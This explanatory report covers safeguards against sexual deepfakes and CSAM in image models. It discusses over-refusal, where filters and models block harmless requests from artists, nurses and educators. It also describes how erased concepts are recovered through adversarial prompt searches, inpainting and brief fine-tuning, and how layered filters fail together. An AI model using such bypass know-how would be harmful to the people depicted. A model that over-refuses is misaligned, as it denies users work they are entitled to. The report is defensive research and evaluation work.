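| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent (trains the model to get the concept wrong) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

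All five methods look nearly perfect in the first column, so a developer who tests an erased model only with ordinary requests will learn very little. The two methods that best withstood the search did the most damage to unrelated concepts. That trade-off may not be inevitable, but it fits how these models work. The weights that draw one thing also help draw many others, so removing one thoroughly damages some of the others.

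Passing one kind of test did not guarantee passing another. Some erased models that had withstood the search still reproduced the concept when given part of a picture that contained it. One recognisably filled in the missing parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Image editors always start from a picture, so good results with text prompts may not carry over to them. A developer who erases nudity from an editor should therefore test it on photographs of consenting adults.

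*SAeUron* (2025) compares its method with several competitors and finds that the others mostly mask concepts rather than remove them. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that some of the random noise patterns from which generation begins can bring back an erased concept without any special prompt. A service that generates millions of pictures will eventually draw such a pattern by accident.

Better erasure won't necessarily stop a model from recreating a removed concept by combining others it retains, a problem that *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) also raises. For example, a model that has lost "nudity" may still be able to produce it by combining the concepts of skin, swimwear and marble statues.

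### Putting the unsafe material in a removable part

A developer could decide during training where the model will store a concept, instead of looking for it in the finished model. In *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Adobe train a model on safe and unsafe pictures together but store what it learns about each in different weights. They then delete the weights for the unsafe material.

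The main design gives each attention layer three parallel branches, called shared, safe and unsafe. Another AI model splits every caption in two. For a picture of a black rifle on a beach, "a rifle" goes to the unsafe branch and "a black object on a beach" goes to the shared one. For a picture of a brown dog, "a dog" goes to the safe branch. The shared branch is always active alongside exactly one of the other two, and the network adds their outputs. The shared branch should therefore learn colour, light and setting from every picture, while the unsafe branch learns what a rifle looks like. If a user later asks for a rifle, the request goes to the safe branch, which has never learned to draw one.

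In a toy experiment with handwritten digits, 0 to 4 counted as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe. All the safe digits in the training data were thin, while the unsafe ones included both thin and thick digits. After the researchers removed the unsafe branch, the model could no longer draw 5 to 9, but it could draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which were absent from its training data, because it had kept what it learned about thickness.

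The researchers then used ImageNet, a collection of about a million pictures sorted into 1,000 classes. They permitted 131 classes of dogs and related animals and restricted the other 869. In the table, accuracy is the share of requests for which a classifier recognised the right class:

| Model | Accuracy, restricted classes | Accuracy, permitted classes | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on everything | 0.67 | 0.82 | 7.92 |
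| Trained only on permitted classes | 0.02 | 0.80 | 10.72 |
| Pristine, unsafe branch removed | 0.00 | 0.81 | 8.35 |

Pristine was at least as safe as the model trained only on permitted pictures, and most of the loss in image quality disappeared. When the researchers put the unsafe branch back, accuracy on the restricted classes rose to 0.42, which shows that much of the model's ability on those classes was in that branch. Prompts that described a restricted object without naming it succeeded 2.8% of the time with Pristine, the same as with the model trained only on permitted pictures, compared with 32.3% for the model trained on everything.

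Removing only the names of restricted objects from captions doesn't stop a model from producing those objects. The researchers trained a second type of network on all the pictures but left the restricted objects' names out of the captions. Descriptions still produced the objects 29.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% with full captions and 6.2% with Pristine. This is also a reason to doubt that deleting celebrities' names from captions would do much to protect their likenesses.

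The trade-off was less favorable on a larger and messier collection of web pictures, where the researchers restricted 11 categories, including weapons and children. The model trained on everything produced restricted content in response to 29.06% of requests, compared with 1.63% for Pristine and 0.11% for the strictly filtered model, which was trained only on permitted pictures. If all requests were equally likely to work, an abuser would need nine attempts for a 95% chance of success with the model trained on everything, 183 with Pristine and 2,722 with the strictly filtered model. Pristine produces better pictures than strict filtering, but at five seconds an image, those attempts would take about 15 minutes with Pristine and nearly four hours with the strictly filtered model.

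ImageNet classes are a weak stand-in for sexual deepfakes. A garbage truck is a separate object that shares little with a dog, and a classifier can detect it. Nudity is closer to an attribute of a person, as thickness is of a digit, and Pristine is built to carry attributes over from unsafe pictures to safe subjects. Someone therefore has to decide which branch learns about skin, anatomy and pose. If the shared branch learns too much about them, the model may be able to put a nude body on a permitted person for the same reason that it could draw a thick 4. If only the unsafe branch learns about them, the model loses some of the benefit of training on unsafe pictures.

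The method also requires the developer to train on the unsafe pictures. That may be acceptable for lawful pictures of consenting adults, but not for child abuse material, which developers must remove from their data regardless of how they modify the model's weights. The main experiments do not test whether further training restores the restricted concepts after the unsafe branch is removed.

### What later training brings back

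Erasure usually leaves most of what the model learned about bodies in place and changes how requests lead to it, so fine-tuning doesn't have to teach the subject from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the usual effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around underlying abilities. If a developer can add the wrapper with little training, someone else can probably remove it with little training too.

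Further training can restore an erased concept even when the new pictures don't show it. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) erased golf balls and the style of Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model on pictures of other things. Golf balls erased with one version of ESD returned after training on only 50 new pictures. A hobbyist who trains a model to draw better landscapes could therefore restore an erased concept without meaning to.

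Aladawi and colleagues also tried to prevent erased concepts from returning with about six minutes of extra training, which limits how the erased model's weights can change. Van Gogh's style then never reached the 30% recognition at which they counted a concept as having returned, although it came close, peaking at 28.6%. For golf balls, the extra training only delayed the return from the first checkpoint to the fourth, and with the other version of ESD it didn't delay it at all. One newer erasure method, Receler, kept both concepts from returning without the extra training, so the choice of method matters a good deal. None of these tests involved nudity or a deliberate attempt to restore an erased concept.

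*PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to resist a deliberate abuser who has the model's weights. The first part of the defence trains the autoencoder's decoder to return a blank picture in place of an unsafe one. This puts an output filter inside the model, where a user can't simply switch it off. The second part makes the model hard to fine-tune. In each round of training, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy on unsafe pictures, as an abuser would, and measures how well the copy draws them. It then changes the original so that the next copy will do worse. Training on harmless pictures at the same time preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

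Before any fine-tuning, 3% of the sexual prompts in one public collection produced an unsafe image in at least one of five attempts, against 40% for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. Image quality hardly changed. With fine-tuning, the difference between Patronus and older defences was much larger:

| Defence | Training it withstood in the tests |
| --- | --- |
| ESD | About two steps |
| SafeGen, a 2024 erasure method | About ten steps |
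| Patronus | About 500 steps, with up to 2,000 unsafe pictures |

Beyond that budget, Patronus began to produce occasional unsafe images. Li and colleagues say it increases the data an abuser needs tenfold and the computation 25-fold. They admit that no defence can stop somebody with unlimited resources, who could always discard the protected weights and train from scratch.

The factor of 25 multiplies a very small number, and 500 steps is half as many as ESD used to erase nudity. Patronus falls well short of Creţu and colleagues' goal of making a model about as hard to alter as to train. It may still stop people who would give up after a failed attempt, but only until someone else shares a version that works. The tests used a model from 2022, and newer models may be easier or harder to protect.

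### Missing facts and missing pictures

The most durable result so far comes from language models. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained without any text about a dangerous subject would be harder to corrupt than one trained on such text and then given safety training. The subject they chose was biology that could help someone make a weapon, and they measured the models' knowledge of it with a public test of related but harmless material.

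The researchers first searched the training documents for terms from a long list. The stricter version of the filter removed every document with at least two matches. The other version used a classifier to review some of the matching documents and keep the harmless ones. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and found no loss in unrelated abilities.

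The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. But those 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which the models originally trained, so the result is far from showing that restoring the knowledge takes as much training as building a new model.

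Image models have done far worse at keeping a concept removed, even when it was filtered out of the training data. Creţu and colleagues found that less than an hour of fine-tuning undid most of the effect of removing images of children from the training data. There are several plausible reasons why facts are harder to restore than visual concepts.

One difference is how much the model has to learn. Expert knowledge of viruses consists of many separate facts, and a model that learns one of them still lacks the others. A hundred pictures of nude bodies have a lot in common, and a model that can already draw faces, hands, skin and swimwear has little left to learn. The knowledge test was also stricter, because a language model has to choose the right answer to each question, while an image model only has to produce a convincing picture, even if much of the anatomy is wrong.

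If this is right, the gap between text and image models comes mostly from the subject matter. A language model would probably relearn a simple missing fact quickly, and an image model might take a long time to relearn a broad technical category such as medical scans. The experiments don't settle this because they differ in model size, amount of missing data and definition of success. A fair test would train an image model without any nude or nearly nude bodies, then count the pictures and training steps it needs to learn to draw them convincingly. It might need many more than a model that learned about nudity and then had it erased.

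The text models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this weakness by adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, but none of their defences held against fine-tuning combined with supplied information. The weakness matters even more for image models, where the supplied information is the photograph of the victim that a user uploads to an editor.

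### Closed, staged or open

The choice of defence depends on whether the developer will publish the weights. Erasure is well worth doing for a closed model, because users can't retrain it unless the provider sells fine-tuning. The provider can use filters and account limits to try to stop the few per cent of requests that still succeed, and can erase again when somebody finds a gap. The developer of an open-weight model has only one chance to erase the concept, before release. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, which points out that nobody can withdraw all the copies once the weights are public.

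There is still a serious case for publishing model weights. Open weights let people study a model, adapt it to languages and uses that its developer ignored, and run it without sending private pictures to a company. They also keep a few companies from controlling the technology. O'Brien and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, count transparency, research and decentralised access among the benefits of open models. Safety research also depends on open weights. Lu and colleagues could test beyond the initial good results because Stable Diffusion's weights were public, and Li and colleagues could build and attack Patronus for the same reason. If only the developer can examine a model, outsiders have to take the developer's claims about erasure largely on trust.

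Supporters of open release can add that withholding one more model achieves little when older models that draw nudes are already on people's computers. This argument is good if the new model gives abusers nothing they would want beyond what they can already run at home, but poor if it makes much more realistic bodies, works from a single photograph or produces video. Developers usually publish new models because they improve on the old ones.

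Staged release falls between closed and open release. The developer first offers the model only as a service, then gives the weights to a limited group of outside testers, and publishes them only if the tests go well. OpenAI did something related in 2021, when it published a small version of GLIDE trained without pictures of people. A staged release delays the benefits of openness, and the weights may leak from the testers. But it lets the developer test the model before publishing the weights, which can't be undone.

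The stages are useful only if the developer is willing to halt the release. Before anyone outside gets the weights, the developer should write down how much fine-tuning the model has to withstand, on which subjects, and what it will do if the model fails. By that standard, a text-to-image model that never learned to draw nude bodies well could be a reasonable candidate for open release if testers find that the ability is slow to add. A photo editor that learned to draw them and then had the concept erased is a bad candidate, because users supply the person's likeness themselves and, with most erasure methods tested so far, could restore the ability to draw nude bodies in an afternoon.

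## Safeguards around a capable model, and what they wrongly block

The provider of a closed model can check every request instead of removing the model's ability to draw nude bodies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a public report on the image tool's risks and tests, acknowledges that without safeguards the tool could make more convincing deepfakes than its predecessor, including sexual ones. With the safeguards on, about one in 200 hostile sexual prompts in OpenAI's own test still produced an unsafe picture. This rate is low, but the checks tend to fail on the same requests, and they also block people who want nothing harmful.

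### One photograph, start to finish

If a user uploads a holiday photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without the clothes, a closed service has seven chances to intervene.

Before the user types anything, the service can check the account and estimate the user's age. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on a video model launched in September 2025, describes a ban on users under 13 and stricter thresholds for anyone the company believes may be under 18. If the estimate is right, this helps with schoolchildren who make deepfakes of classmates. It does not stop the adult in this example, but the provider can suspend the account later.

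A language model then screens the text. In ChatGPT this happens before the request reaches the image model, so refusing a blunt request to undress someone takes little compute. But the text alone is often ambiguous. A request to change a woman's outfit is routine if the photograph comes from a clothing catalogue, but may be abusive if it shows a classmate.

The text screen also has to understand requests at least as well as the image model does, and image models have become much better at this. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two Stable Diffusion 3.5 models with five that combine image generation with a language model, all with their external safeguards off. On long, descriptive prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, the Stable Diffusion models produced them 20% and 28% of the time, and the combined models 30% to 61%. Part of the gap arose because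 the Stable Diffusion models didn't understand the prompts. On 50 complicated prompts, they produced garbled pictures 80% and 66% of the time, and the classifier rated almost all of these safe. When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, neither Stable Diffusion model produced anything unsafe, but several of the combined models still did, so a list of banned English words would be a worse filter for the newer kind of model than it was for the older kind.

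The next safeguards are checks on the photograph. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* describes how the company compares uploads with the fingerprints of known abuse images and runs a classifier made by Thorn to find new ones. Runway, which makes video generators, lists the same two checks in *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Neither check flags the colleague's holiday picture, because nothing in it is illegal.

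Classifiers that estimate whether a photograph shows a real person, and whether that person might be a minor, are more useful here. Sora 2 set tighter limits on everything a user made from an upload that showed signs of a minor. In 2025 Google gave developers who used its Imagen models a setting that allowed no people, adults only, or people of any age. Any such check will sometimes mistake a 17-year-old for an adult. A photograph of an adult is not by itself evidence of abuse, so OpenAI also analyses the photograph and the text together to look for malicious edits.

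The assistant may also decline, because developers train its language model to refuse abusive requests. The model can base its refusal on the whole conversation, including an earlier remark that the woman in the photograph would be furious. But refusal is a learned tendency, so a request unlike any in its training examples may get through.

If the image model produces a picture, another model checks it before the user sees it. This is probably the most valuable check against nudity, because it examines the picture itself instead of predicting the result from the request, and it catches nudes that nobody asked for. But it can't detect whether the person consented, and if its rule covers only nudity, it will allow an edit that puts the colleague in a bikini.

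OpenAI marks pictures that pass its checks with C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. A screenshot drops the metadata but should keep the watermark. The marks help platforms label a picture and investigators trace it. They matter more as other ways of spotting fakes weaken. Leng and colleagues found that detection software, even from commercial vendors, did worse on images from the combined models. A reliable label removes much of the harm from political fakes and fraud, but much less from a sexual deepfake, because the person shown suffers even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

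Abuse monitoring is the last safeguard and looks for patterns across requests. In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find child abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. Monitoring seriously hinders an abuser who needs hundreds of attempts, but it acts too late to stop one who succeeds on the first.

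### What got through in OpenAI's test

OpenAI tested the whole system for Images 2.5 with prompts it designed to break its rules. The table gives results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the tool's two models. The last column shows the share of all unsafe images that reached the user, assuming that everything OpenAI counts as a blocked unsafe image would have been unsafe.

| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe pictures missed |
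| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

Prompts on most subjects most often produced a harmless picture, but sexual prompts were most often blocked. OpenAI therefore depends on its safeguards much more for sexual content than for other subjects. The figures don't show what the model would have drawn without those safeguards, because OpenAI refuses some requests before they reach the image model.

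The apparent success in the sexual category rests on a small sample. The percentages are consistent with a test of 193 prompts in which one unsafe picture reached the user, compared with four for the previous version, Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in this column is statistically significant. The failure rate for extremism was 0.00%, on what appear to be 39 prompts. A system that failed 2% of the time would have about a 45% chance of producing no failures in 39 prompts.

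If every attempt had a one in 193 chance of success, an abuser would need 577 attempts to be 95% sure of getting an unsafe picture. That is good protection if OpenAI might suspend the account after a handful of attempts, but a persistent abuser would improve those odds by reusing whichever prompt worked. These results also don't give a rate for sexual deepfakes, because the sexual category doesn't separate real people from invented ones, and OpenAI counts some "compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category with a rate of 1.64%. OpenAI has since released a newer version, Images 2.6.

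### Errors that coincide

Companies often describe their safeguards as layers, which invites people to multiply. Suppose three checks miss 10%, 20% and 5% of abusive requests. If their errors were independent, a request would get past all three with probability

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 abusive requests, ten would succeed.

But some requests are hard for every check. Suppose 1% of abusive requests get past all three, and the errors are independent on the other 99%. To keep each check's overall miss rate the same, the rates on those other requests have to be slightly lower, at about 9.1%, 19.2% and 4.0%. The combined miss rate is then

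0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091 × 0.192 × 0.040 ≈ 0.0107.

About 107 requests now succeed instead of ten, although testing each check separately would give the same results as before. In the worst case, everything the best check misses also gets past the other two, and the combined miss rate is 5%.

The checks in real products are likely to miss some of the same things. In Images 2.5, the same safety model checks both the uploaded photograph and the finished picture. If it mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult in the photograph, it will probably make the same mistake in the picture. All the checks also apply the same written policy, so they all miss any kind of abuse that the policy doesn't cover.

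Different companies also share weaknesses, at least in detecting child abuse. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, and two of them, from Thorn and Google, account for the overwhelming majority of those that platforms disclose using. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents a free model that smaller developers can use to screen text and images. Shared tools like this give small firms protection they couldn't build themselves, but they also give those firms the same blind spots.

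In November 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier for child abuse images, along with figures on how well it works for different groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that it caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed Black children two and a half to four times as often. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and think it reasonable to expect similar biases in rival classifiers, whose makers publish no such figures. If they are right, adding a second classifier would help these children less than its average accuracy suggests, because it would tend to miss the same images.

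### 9,900 blocked requests a day

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1% of them abusive. The other 990,000 are legitimate, and a false-alarm rate of 1% blocks 9,900 of them. If the checks catch 99% of the abusive requests, they also block 9,900 of those, so half of all blocked requests are harmless. Abuse may be much rarer. If only one request in 1,000 is abusive, the same checks block 9,990 legitimate requests and 990 abusive ones.

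Adding checks blocks more legitimate requests. Three checks that each have a 1% false-alarm rate, with independent errors, would together block about 3% of legitimate requests, or 29,400 a day. More overlap between their errors would lower that total, because a user whose request is wrongly blocked by all three checks still loses only one picture.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, or about 570 million a day. At that volume, a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly block more than five million images a day.

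A better classifier can cut false alarms without missing more abuse. OpenAI estimates that its new child abuse classifier flags 48% fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. It still leaves plenty of mistakes for people to catch. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, an early tester, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. When a flag can lead to a police report, a person at the company has to check the picture first.

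### The people who get blocked

False alarms affect some users more than others. They are rare for someone who wants a picture of a mountain, but more likely for a life-drawing teacher, a nurse preparing a leaflet on breast examination or a cartoonist drawing a president in handcuffs, because their everyday work involves images close to what the rules prohibit.

OpenAI published both kinds of error for Sora 2. Testers first collected prompts on sensitive subjects and ran them through a version of the model that refuses nothing. OpenAI then applied the product's checks to the resulting videos:

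| Content | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Self-harm shows the trade-off most clearly, with the fewest misses and the most false alarms. For sexual content, both rates were lower when a real person's likeness was involved. That may be because the rule is simpler, since a checker can block any nude of a real person without deciding whether it is art or pornography, as it must for an invented person. These rates come from a test built around sensitive subjects, so the rate for everyday videos was probably lower.

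The report on Images 2.5 contains no comparable figure, because OpenAI tested only prompts meant to break the rules. A service that blocked every request would have received a perfect score for preventing unsafe pictures. Without a second test on harmless requests, outsiders can't tell whether a safer version got better at identifying harmful requests or just blocked more requests overall.

*OVERT* (2025), an academic benchmark by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, tests image models for over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests. It contains 4,600 benign prompts that sound harmful, in nine categories, and 1,785 that are harmful. The researchers found over-refusal to be widespread among leading models. Rewriting the prompts could reduce it, but often changed what the user had asked for. A benchmark like this goes out of date as fast as the products do, and its writers have to choose what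 counts as benign, which is disputed for a nude or a political caricature.

Nudity classifiers have also treated women's bodies differently from men's. In 2023 Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann of the Guardian tested classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and found that they rated photographs of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable photographs of men. Microsoft's classifier gave a bare-chested Mauro a raciness score of 22%, which rose to 97% when he put on a bra. The classifiers also flagged a medical picture of a breast examination. Those products are old now, and newer safety models that reason about context ought to do better, at least on the medical picture.

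Part of the difference is deliberate. The recitals to the European ban count exposed female breasts as intimate and don't mention male ones, so a provider that follows them has to treat the two differently. The image model can add to the imbalance. When Leng and colleagues asked for explicit pictures without specifying a gender, Bagel drew women 80% of the time and another model only 18%. On a model like Bagel, a stricter filter for female bodies would block even people who asked for "a person".

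### OpenAI loosens its rules

In March 2025 OpenAI put image generation inside ChatGPT and moved away from refusing whole subjects. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote in a post at the time that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on preventing real-world harm, and that employees of AI companies should not decide what everybody else may create. Earlier models had refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied there was something offensive about being heavy. Under the new approach, ChatGPT could show hateful symbols in educational settings and draw public figures, who could ask OpenAI to exclude them. OpenAI kept stricter rules for anything involving minors.

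OpenAI (2025) wrote in its safety report for the same launch that the model's ability to edit uploaded photographs and its photorealism brought new risks. Both make it easier to create a deepfake of a private person.

Still, the reasoning is sound for much of what the old rules blocked. A company that serves a large part of the world's internet users has some of the power of a censor, and a refused drawing leaves nothing for a court or newspaper to examine. Satire is the hardest case, because a good caricature of a politician is deliberately compromising and the politician would gladly suppress it.

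The free-expression argument is much weaker for sexual deepfakes, because refusing to undress a stranger's photograph blocks almost nothing that users have a right to make. The argument therefore supports lenient rules for invented figures and political cartoons, but strict ones when a user uploads a photograph of a real person and asks for nudity. Broad refusals of "sexual content" hurt artists and sex educators without protecting the person in the photograph any more than the narrower rule would.

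### Asking the person first

No classifier can detect consent, but a service can ask for it in advance. Sora 2 did this with a feature called cameos. Users recorded a short clip of their face and voice in the app to verify their identity and capture their likeness. They chose who could put them in videos, and could later withdraw permission or remove a video. OpenAI blocked videos of other real people, did not let users generate public figures from text, and restricted uploads of photographs that showed people.

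This protects private people far better than guessing from a photograph, because using someone's likeness is blocked by default. But someone who lets friends use their likeness hasn't agreed to every scene they might think of, so OpenAI still ran classifiers for non-consensual nudity on videos of real people. The European ban requires consent to intimate material to be specific and explicit, and a general permission to appear in friends' videos would fall well short. A cameo also protects people only inside the product that offers it.

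Opt-in consent works badly for satire because few politicians would record their faces so that others could mock them, and a service that requires it gives each politician a veto. The opt-out that Jang described allows satire until the politician objects, but it would be a terrible rule for sexual images, since most victims don't know in advance that they need to object. A service could sensibly require opt-in consent for anything intimate and allow other pictures of public figures without it.

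Cameos lasted less than seven months in their original form. A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) states that Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of a cull of side projects that used too much server capacity, and gives no indication that the consent system had failed.

### Guard the ability or remove it

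Developers have a respectable case for guarding an ability instead of removing it. A guard can apply different rules to different users, as Sora 2 did for teenagers, while removing the ability denies it to medical illustrators as well as abusers. Guarding also avoids the loss of anatomical accuracy that strict data filters have sometimes caused.

Speed may be the strongest argument for safeguards around a model. After outside testers probed Sora 2, OpenAI adjusted its prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds. A company can make that kind of change in days. A developer who had relied entirely on filtering the training data would have to filter it again and retrain the model from scratch to fix a mistake. Concept erasure takes less work than retraining, but developers need to test its side effects on other subjects each time.

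A company can weaken a safeguard as quickly as it can repair one. xAI's Grok had moderation available, yet users generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after it gained one-click editing, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). A safeguard lasts only while the company wants to keep it, even when a rival's less restricted product is gaining users. Some safeguards also have exceptions by design. OpenAI scanned Sora's inputs and outputs for child abuse material, including those of business customers, "unless customers meet strict criteria for removal". There may be good reasons for such exceptions, but if the model were unable to produce this material, removing the scanning would not let a customer generate it.

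Safeguards can also be missing from copies of a model that run outside the company's platform. Stability AI describes filtering prompts and monitoring attempts to make unsafe images "on our platform". Someone who downloads one of its open models gets the default watermark but not the filters or the monitoring. A closed model whose weights leaked would lose those protections too, so the choice between guarding a capability and removing it matters even to a company with excellent filters and no plans to publish its weights.

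A company can make this choice separately for each product. Realistic nudes of people in uploaded photographs have very little legitimate use in a general photo editor, so its developer could remove as much of the ability to make them as possible and put safeguards around the rest. A separate model for life drawing or medical illustration could keep the ability to depict naked bodies but accept no photographs. This would avoid wrongly blocking most of the artists and nurses, but the company would have to maintain two models and would refuse the few people who want a nude edit of their own picture.

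## Testing a model without making illegal images

A company that removes a photo editor's ability to draw nude bodies still has to show that the ability is gone. The obvious test is to ask for the forbidden picture many times and count how often the editor produces it. For AI CSAM, that test is a crime in the UK and the US, and for NCII it can produce a sexual image of a real person. Testers therefore use lawful substitutes, which are better for comparing two defences than for showing that either is good enough. Britain has passed a law that could let some organisations run the direct test, but in November 2026 they were still waiting for permission.

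### What testers may not do

Red-teaming usually works by trial and error. Testers write a prompt, look at the result, change the prompt and report whatever gets past the safeguards. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out that in the US even an unsuccessful attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful, whatever the tester's intention, so proof that the model refused would not be a defence.

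Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, set out who may do what, mainly under US law:

| | Public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access CSAM | No | Only in narrow cases | Yes | Yes |
| Use fingerprints of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Only in narrow cases | Yes | Yes |
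| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Only law enforcement can directly test whether a model generates CSAM, and Kale and colleagues note that it may lack the money or expertise. The legal restrictions also make some defences hard to build. Patronus, for example, trains a model on unsafe images to help it resist fine-tuning, and these can include legal adult images but not CSAM. Kale and colleagues still consider the restrictions ethical and necessary, and ask for secure access for vetted institutions, not a general exemption.

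Testers have more freedom with images of adults, because an adult can consent to the use of their photograph. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swap services, 70% of which put a face on a nude body when asked. But if the person in the photograph has not consented, a successful test creates a new sexual deepfake, even if nobody outside the laboratory sees it.

### Lawful substitutes

A proxy concept is a harmless combination that stands in for the forbidden one, such as a child wearing glasses in the experiments by Creţu and colleagues. Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blond people and of people in glasses. Once the models had seen enough examples of each, they could draw blond people in glasses, although no training picture had shown both.

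A proxy test shows that a model can combine concepts, and it lets a developer compare two filters under the same conditions. It does not measure how often the model would produce the real material, which may be harder or easier to generate than the proxy. A developer could use several proxies of varying difficulty, but would still have to guess how difficult the real material is by comparison. Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised organisations repeat proxy experiments on real material to find out which proxies predict the real results. Until somebody does, a low success rate on a proxy is weak evidence that a model is safe.

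To reduce the risk to real people, a tester can generate a photograph of somebody who does not exist and ask the editor to undress that person, as Indicator's reporters did with nudify sites. This works well for adults, but the invented person may resemble a real one. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six synthetic face systems that found apparent matches to real people in the training data in every system, although human reviewers rejected some of the matches. A service may also treat a synthetic photograph differently from a real one. The method does not work for children, because a sexual image of an invented child can be just as illegal.

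Developers can avoid making illegal images by testing separately whether a model can depict clothed children and whether it can depict adult nudity. A developer might find that a model draws clothed children reliably but produces no adult nudity in 3,000 attempts. If the ability to combine concepts depends on the product of the separate abilities, this result is good evidence that the model will rarely produce AI CSAM from a typed request. If the model draws both well, the developer should assume that it can combine them.

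Results from text prompts may not hold for image editing, though, because giving the model part of a picture can bring back an erased concept. An adapter added later may also supply the missing ability. Even this test carries some legal risk, because a request for a nude adult can produce an image of someone who looks 17. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warns that testers can commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal imagery.

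### Inspecting an adapter without drawing anything

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, avoid pictures entirely. They ask whether somebody trained an adapter directly on CSAM, which a model-sharing site needs to know before it publishes the file. Their method, Gaussian probing, measures how the adapter changes the model's internal signals:

1. The program loads the base model with the adapter attached.
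2. It feeds the denoising network random noise, using the same noise for every adapter and no prompt that describes a picture.
3. The network runs for 30 denoising steps while the program records the signals in selected layers. The program never decodes the result into a picture.
4. It averages the signals over all the steps and all the noise samples.
5. A simple classifier, trained on adapters that people have already labelled, uses these averages to sort the new adapter into ordinary, adult sexual or CSAM.

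With m noise samples and T steps, the average for an adapter Δ is

Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) · Σⱼ Σₜ hₜ(Δ, νⱼ),

where νⱼ is one noise sample and hₜ is the recorded signal at step t. An adapter trained on sexual pictures changes how the network removes noise even when nobody asks for a sexual picture, and that change shows up in the average.

A simpler method would classify the adapter's weights directly, but such a classifier can do well by detecting size rather than sexual content. Among about 1,000 adapters for the image model SDXL from Civitai, the sexual ones tended to be larger. When the researchers evened out the size of the weight changes, the weight-based classifier's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the score for Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The score is the chance that a random sexual adapter ranks above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing.

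For the main test, the researchers gained access to adapters specialised for CSAM through authorised organisations, without handling the abuse images themselves. The classifier caught every one. The fourth column below gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n adapters, if the adapters are independent and typical:

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Caught | Miss rate not ruled out | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged as CSAM |
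| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% | Under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 8% | Under 1% |
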